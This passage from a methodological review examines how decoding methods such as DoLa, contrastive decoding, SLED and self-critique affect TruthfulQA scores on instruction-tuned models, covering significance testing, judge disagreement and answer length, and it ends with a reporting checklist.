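| 8–23 | 59.5 | −1.5 |
| 16–31 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Every fourth layer, 0–28 | 58.5 | −2.5 |
| Layer 8 only | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Layer 16 only | 60.0 | −1.0 |
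| Layer 24 only | 58.0 | −3.0 |

The best three of the seven DoLa configurations are only two questions behind greedy decoding. That gap would mean little for a single configuration, but picking the best of seven favours DoLa. If all seven were exactly as good as greedy decoding and each disagreed with it on 14% of the questions, the rate Sun found for sampling at T = 0.3, each measured difference would have a standard deviation of 2.6 pp. By the earlier formula, with ρ = 0.5, the best of the seven should then beat greedy decoding by about 2.5 pp through luck alone, but it was 1.0 pp behind.

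Greedy decoding could have come first in the sweep by chance, so the result doesn't show that DoLa does harm. If eight equally good methods had independent scores, greedy decoding would come first one time in eight. If the seven versions of DoLa mostly changed the same answers (ρ = 0.9), all seven would score below greedy decoding about a third of the time. The sweep is much stronger evidence against a gain of 12 pp, the smallest that DoLa achieved on this test with the original LLaMA models. Even if DoLa and greedy decoding disagreed on 30% of the questions, 12 pp would be three standard deviations of the difference between their scores.

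Sun's comparison is also limited because it uses a rewritten version of DoLa, as the official code needs an old, patched library that doesn't support Llama 3. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) gives an idea of how much a rewrite can matter. It compares an adapted version of DoLa with DoLa's original rule on the same 101 image questions, using nine models that read both images and text. The two versions got the same number right on five models and differed by one answer on two. The original rule got five more right on Gemma-3 and six fewer on Phi-3.5-Vision. A similar discrepancy in Sun's code could turn a 1 pp loss into a gain, but it is very unlikely to produce a 12 pp gain.

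### Stronger contrast and less informative answers

Sun also varied the weight in contrastive decoding from 0.1 to 2.0. (Sun calls this weight α, but it corresponds to λ here, not to the threshold.) The share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and the share that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Truthfulness stayed between 84% and 93% without a trend. Sun concludes that the method makes the model more cautious rather than more accurate.

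Most of these figures come from 50 questions per setting, so 66% and 40% correspond to 33 and 20 answers. Each percentage has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The fall across the whole range is probably real, but a difference of a few points between neighbouring weights could easily be due to chance.

Nor does the 66% show that a weak contrast beats greedy decoding, whose 61.0% comes from a different number of questions. Sun reports a matched comparison at a weight of 0.5, on 100 questions:

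| | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
| Contrastive decoding, weight 0.5 | 93 | 61 | 57 |

A paper that reported only truthfulness would show a gain of 27 pp here. By the combined score, contrastive decoding is two questions behind.

### Temperature as a baseline

Sampling at T = 0.3 needs no new code, and on 100 questions it scored 2.0 pp higher than greedy decoding. That was more than DoLa, contrastive decoding or any of the three trained add-ons gained on the same number of questions. On all 817 questions, the gain was 1.0 pp, from 61.1% to 62.1%.

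An exact McNemar test, which compares the methods on the same questions, gives little evidence that sampling is better than greedy decoding. The two methods disagreed on 114 questions, of which sampling won 61 and greedy decoding won 53. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 51% of the time. To reach the usual 5% significance level, sampling would have needed about 68 wins and 46 losses, a lead of 2.7 pp.

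The same counts give a confidence interval. The lead is 8 questions out of 817, or 0.98 pp, and its standard error is 1.31 pp. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

$$0.98 \pm 1.96 \times 1.31 = -1.6 \text{ to } +3.5 \text{ pp}$$

Sun's interval, obtained by resampling the questions many times, agrees to within 0.1 pp. A reader who has only the two percentages can't count wins and losses and has to treat the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, which increases the margin of error from 2.6 to 4.7 pp.

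An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two methods are equivalent. This interval is compatible with a small loss and with a gain of 3.5 pp, which many papers would present as a success. To claim equivalence, a researcher has to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that range. TruthfulQA is too small for such fine distinctions. At the same rate of disagreement, it would take about 11,000 questions to detect a true gain of 1 pp 80% of the time.

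Sun tested two other methods on all 817 questions. TRACE-LD, a small trained network that adjusts token scores, was 1.0 pp ahead of greedy decoding on 100 questions but 2.0 pp behind on the full set. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its first answer, gained 3.1 pp, with 68 wins and 43 losses. Of the three differences, only this one has a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.022).

Making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, though, and Sun didn't adjust for that. Holm's correction, a standard remedy, first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.017. The smallest is self-critique's, and it is above that threshold, so none of the three differences counts as significant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, where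 they retested five training methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None significantly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, as judged by GPT-4o.

A baseline can also be too weak. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) measures how often models that describe images mention objects that aren't in the picture. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, ordinary sampling scored 31.2, a contrastive method 28.8 and greedy decoding 22.8, where lower is better. The contrastive method improves on sampling, but greedy decoding, which turns sampling off, reduces invented objects more.

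Changing the prompt is another simple alternative. Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its score from 61.0% to 73.0% on 200 questions. A version that asked for brief reasoning and a short answer scored 75.0%, with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones. Both gains are far larger than any decoding method achieved in the study. A serious limitation is that Sun no longer has the texts of the step-by-step answers, so other judges can't score them.

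### The same answers under three judges

In Sun's extended study, two more judges, Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra, scored the same greedy answers and self-critique revisions as the original judge, using the same instructions. The last two columns split the result by whether the revision was shorter or longer than the first answer.

| Judge | First answer | Revision | Difference (95% interval) | 382 shorter revisions | 408 longer revisions |
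|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6) | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 (+0.1 to +5.3) | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 (−6.5 to −1.5) | 0.0 | −7.4 |

With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, self-critique makes the model worse, and the interval excludes zero. The whole disagreement comes from the longer revisions. Sun allowed 128 tokens for the first answer and 256 for the revision. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stop mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions.

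The judges disagree mainly about truthfulness. Sun hypothesizes that longer answers make more claims, and that a strict judge fails the whole answer if any claim is false. Phrases like "Here is the revised answer:" also appear mostly in the longer revisions, so we can't use these data to separate the effect of length from that of style or of finishing a sentence. Without human marks, we can't tell which judge is right.

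Repeating the scoring with the same judge can also change a result. When Sun ran Llama-3.3-70B again on the TRACE-LD and greedy answers, TRACE-LD's 2.0 pp loss became a 1.0 pp gain, although the two sets of marks agreed on 94.5% of the answers. The original scoring program could fall back on a simple rule after an error, which may explain some of the change. Scores also varied with the wording of the judge's instructions, and the same 100 greedy answers scored 76%, 80% and 83% under three versions.

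Large differences are more robust to a change of judge. Amatya and colleagues found that a second judge changed up to a third of their TruthfulQA marks, but two training methods that had lowered accuracy by 18 and 25 percentage points under the first judge still lowered it under the second. A gain of 2 or 3 points measured by a single judge deserves much less confidence. This applies to the gains in Sun's DoLa sweep, which only Llama-3.3-70B has scored.

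A comparison of decoding methods should hold the judge, its instructions and the token limit constant, along with the decoding settings. Answers can still differ in length under the same token limit. On 200 questions, TRACE-LD's answers averaged 55 tokens and greedy decoding's averaged 31. Researchers should report answer lengths and check whether a gain also appears among answers of similar length.

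### Other tests of DoLa and SLED in 2026

Two other groups tested DoLa on open-ended TruthfulQA in 2026, each as a baseline for a new method. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, used the upper half of the layers for every model, which makes theirs a fixed-configuration test, and Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested SLED as well and also used a language model as the judge. The combined scores, with greedy decoding before the arrow, were:

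| | DoLa (Subbalakshmi and colleagues) | DoLa (Ryu and colleagues) | SLED (Ryu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 37.8 → 44.1 | 44.4 → 39.3 | 44.4 → 42.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 49.9 → 48.7 | 41.6 → 43.0 | 41.6 → 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 → 32.1 | 39.7 → 34.3 | 39.7 → 41.7 |

(Ryu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B. Subbalakshmi and colleagues don't label theirs as such.)

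On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa gained 6.3 pp in one study and lost 5.1 pp in the other. In Yu and colleagues' tuned results, it gained 15 pp on the same model. DoLa can therefore help instruction-tuned models, but a gain isn't guaranteed. The judges differ, and the implementations, prompts and penalties may differ too, so we can't tell from the published scores which of these explains the different results.

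The agreement on Qwen2.5-7B is more informative, because DoLa lost heavily in both studies, as it did with the upper layers in He and colleagues' tests. Subbalakshmi and colleagues also report that the share of "I have no comment" answers rose from 6.0% to 30.5% with DoLa, which explains why truthfulness went up by 15 pp while the combined score fell by 10. The same happened on the 14B and 32B Qwen models.

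SLED's three differences are all 2 percentage points or less, and Ryu and colleagues give no intervals for them. Even if the scores cover all 817 questions, chance could account for any of these differences.

The number of questions is also uncertain in the other study. Subbalakshmi and colleagues say they used all 817, but their truthfulness scores for greedy decoding and DoLa are all multiples of 0.25%, which is consistent with 400 questions but not with 817. A smaller sample would make DoLa's gain of 6.3 percentage points less certain, but the gain would still be hard to attribute to chance alone.

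The choice of baseline also matters for DESCAPE, Ryu and colleagues' own method. DESCAPE follows five candidate continuations at once, so beam search is a fairer comparison than greedy decoding. Its lead on the three models is 4.1, 1.8 and 2.5 pp over greedy decoding, but 3.6, 0.8 and 0.7 pp over beam search.

### Why DoLa's original gains may not carry over

DoLa's gains of 12 to 17 pp came from base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Later results seem to differ because of instruction tuning more than model age. Sakai and colleagues found that DoLa still raised MC1 on the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 31.6 to 35.6, with a layer bucket chosen for TruthfulQA. On the instruction-tuned version, Subbalakshmi and colleagues measured a fall from 39.4 to 38.2, and Yu and colleagues found almost no change. However, the three groups used different code and layer choices, which limits the comparison.

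Refusals may partly explain the differences on open-ended answers. DoLa improved LLaMA-33B's combined score largely by reducing its refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied "I have no comment" to only 7.5% of Sun's first 200 questions, compared with 38% for LLaMA-33B, so DoLa had much less room to improve its score this way. But fewer refusals can't explain DoLa's gain in *Listen to the Layers*, where DoLa raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 13.5% to 16.75%.

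DoLa's threshold of 0.1 is another possible reason. When the top token has more than 10/11 (about 91%) of the probability, no other token can pass the threshold, so DoLa picks the same token as greedy decoding unless a repetition penalty changes the choice.

Instruction tuning makes such near-certainty more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruction-tuned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. For Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised the share of such answers from 6.5% to 25.1%, and the number of them that were wrong from 38 to 596. They then tried five remedies that need no retraining, including DoLa. These removed at most about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

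This would explain why DoLa changes fewer answers on tuned models, but not why it sometimes lowers the score. It also hasn't been tested as an explanation of the lost gains. A direct test would run the same DoLa code on a base model and its instruction-tuned version, with the same questions, prompt, token limit and judges, and record how often DoLa picks a different token than greedy decoding does.

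### What to report

Sun ends with a seven-point checklist for truthfulness studies. This version adds the settings and tuning budgets covered earlier:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Settings | Every setting of every method, including the baseline, and any value that differs between benchmarks |
| Tuning budget | The number of configurations tried for each method, including exploratory runs, and which questions decided between them |
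| Baselines | Greedy decoding, a temperature sweep and a short reasoning prompt, on the same questions |
| Questions | The benchmark version, the number of questions, and any overlap with training data |
| Differences | Wins and losses against greedy decoding, a paired 95% interval, and the number of comparisons made |
| Output | The token limit for each pass, average length, and the share of answers that refuse or stop mid-sentence |
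| Judges | At least two from different model families, with versions and instructions, and separate results for truthfulness and informativeness |
| Files | Every answer and every mark, so that others can score the same texts again |
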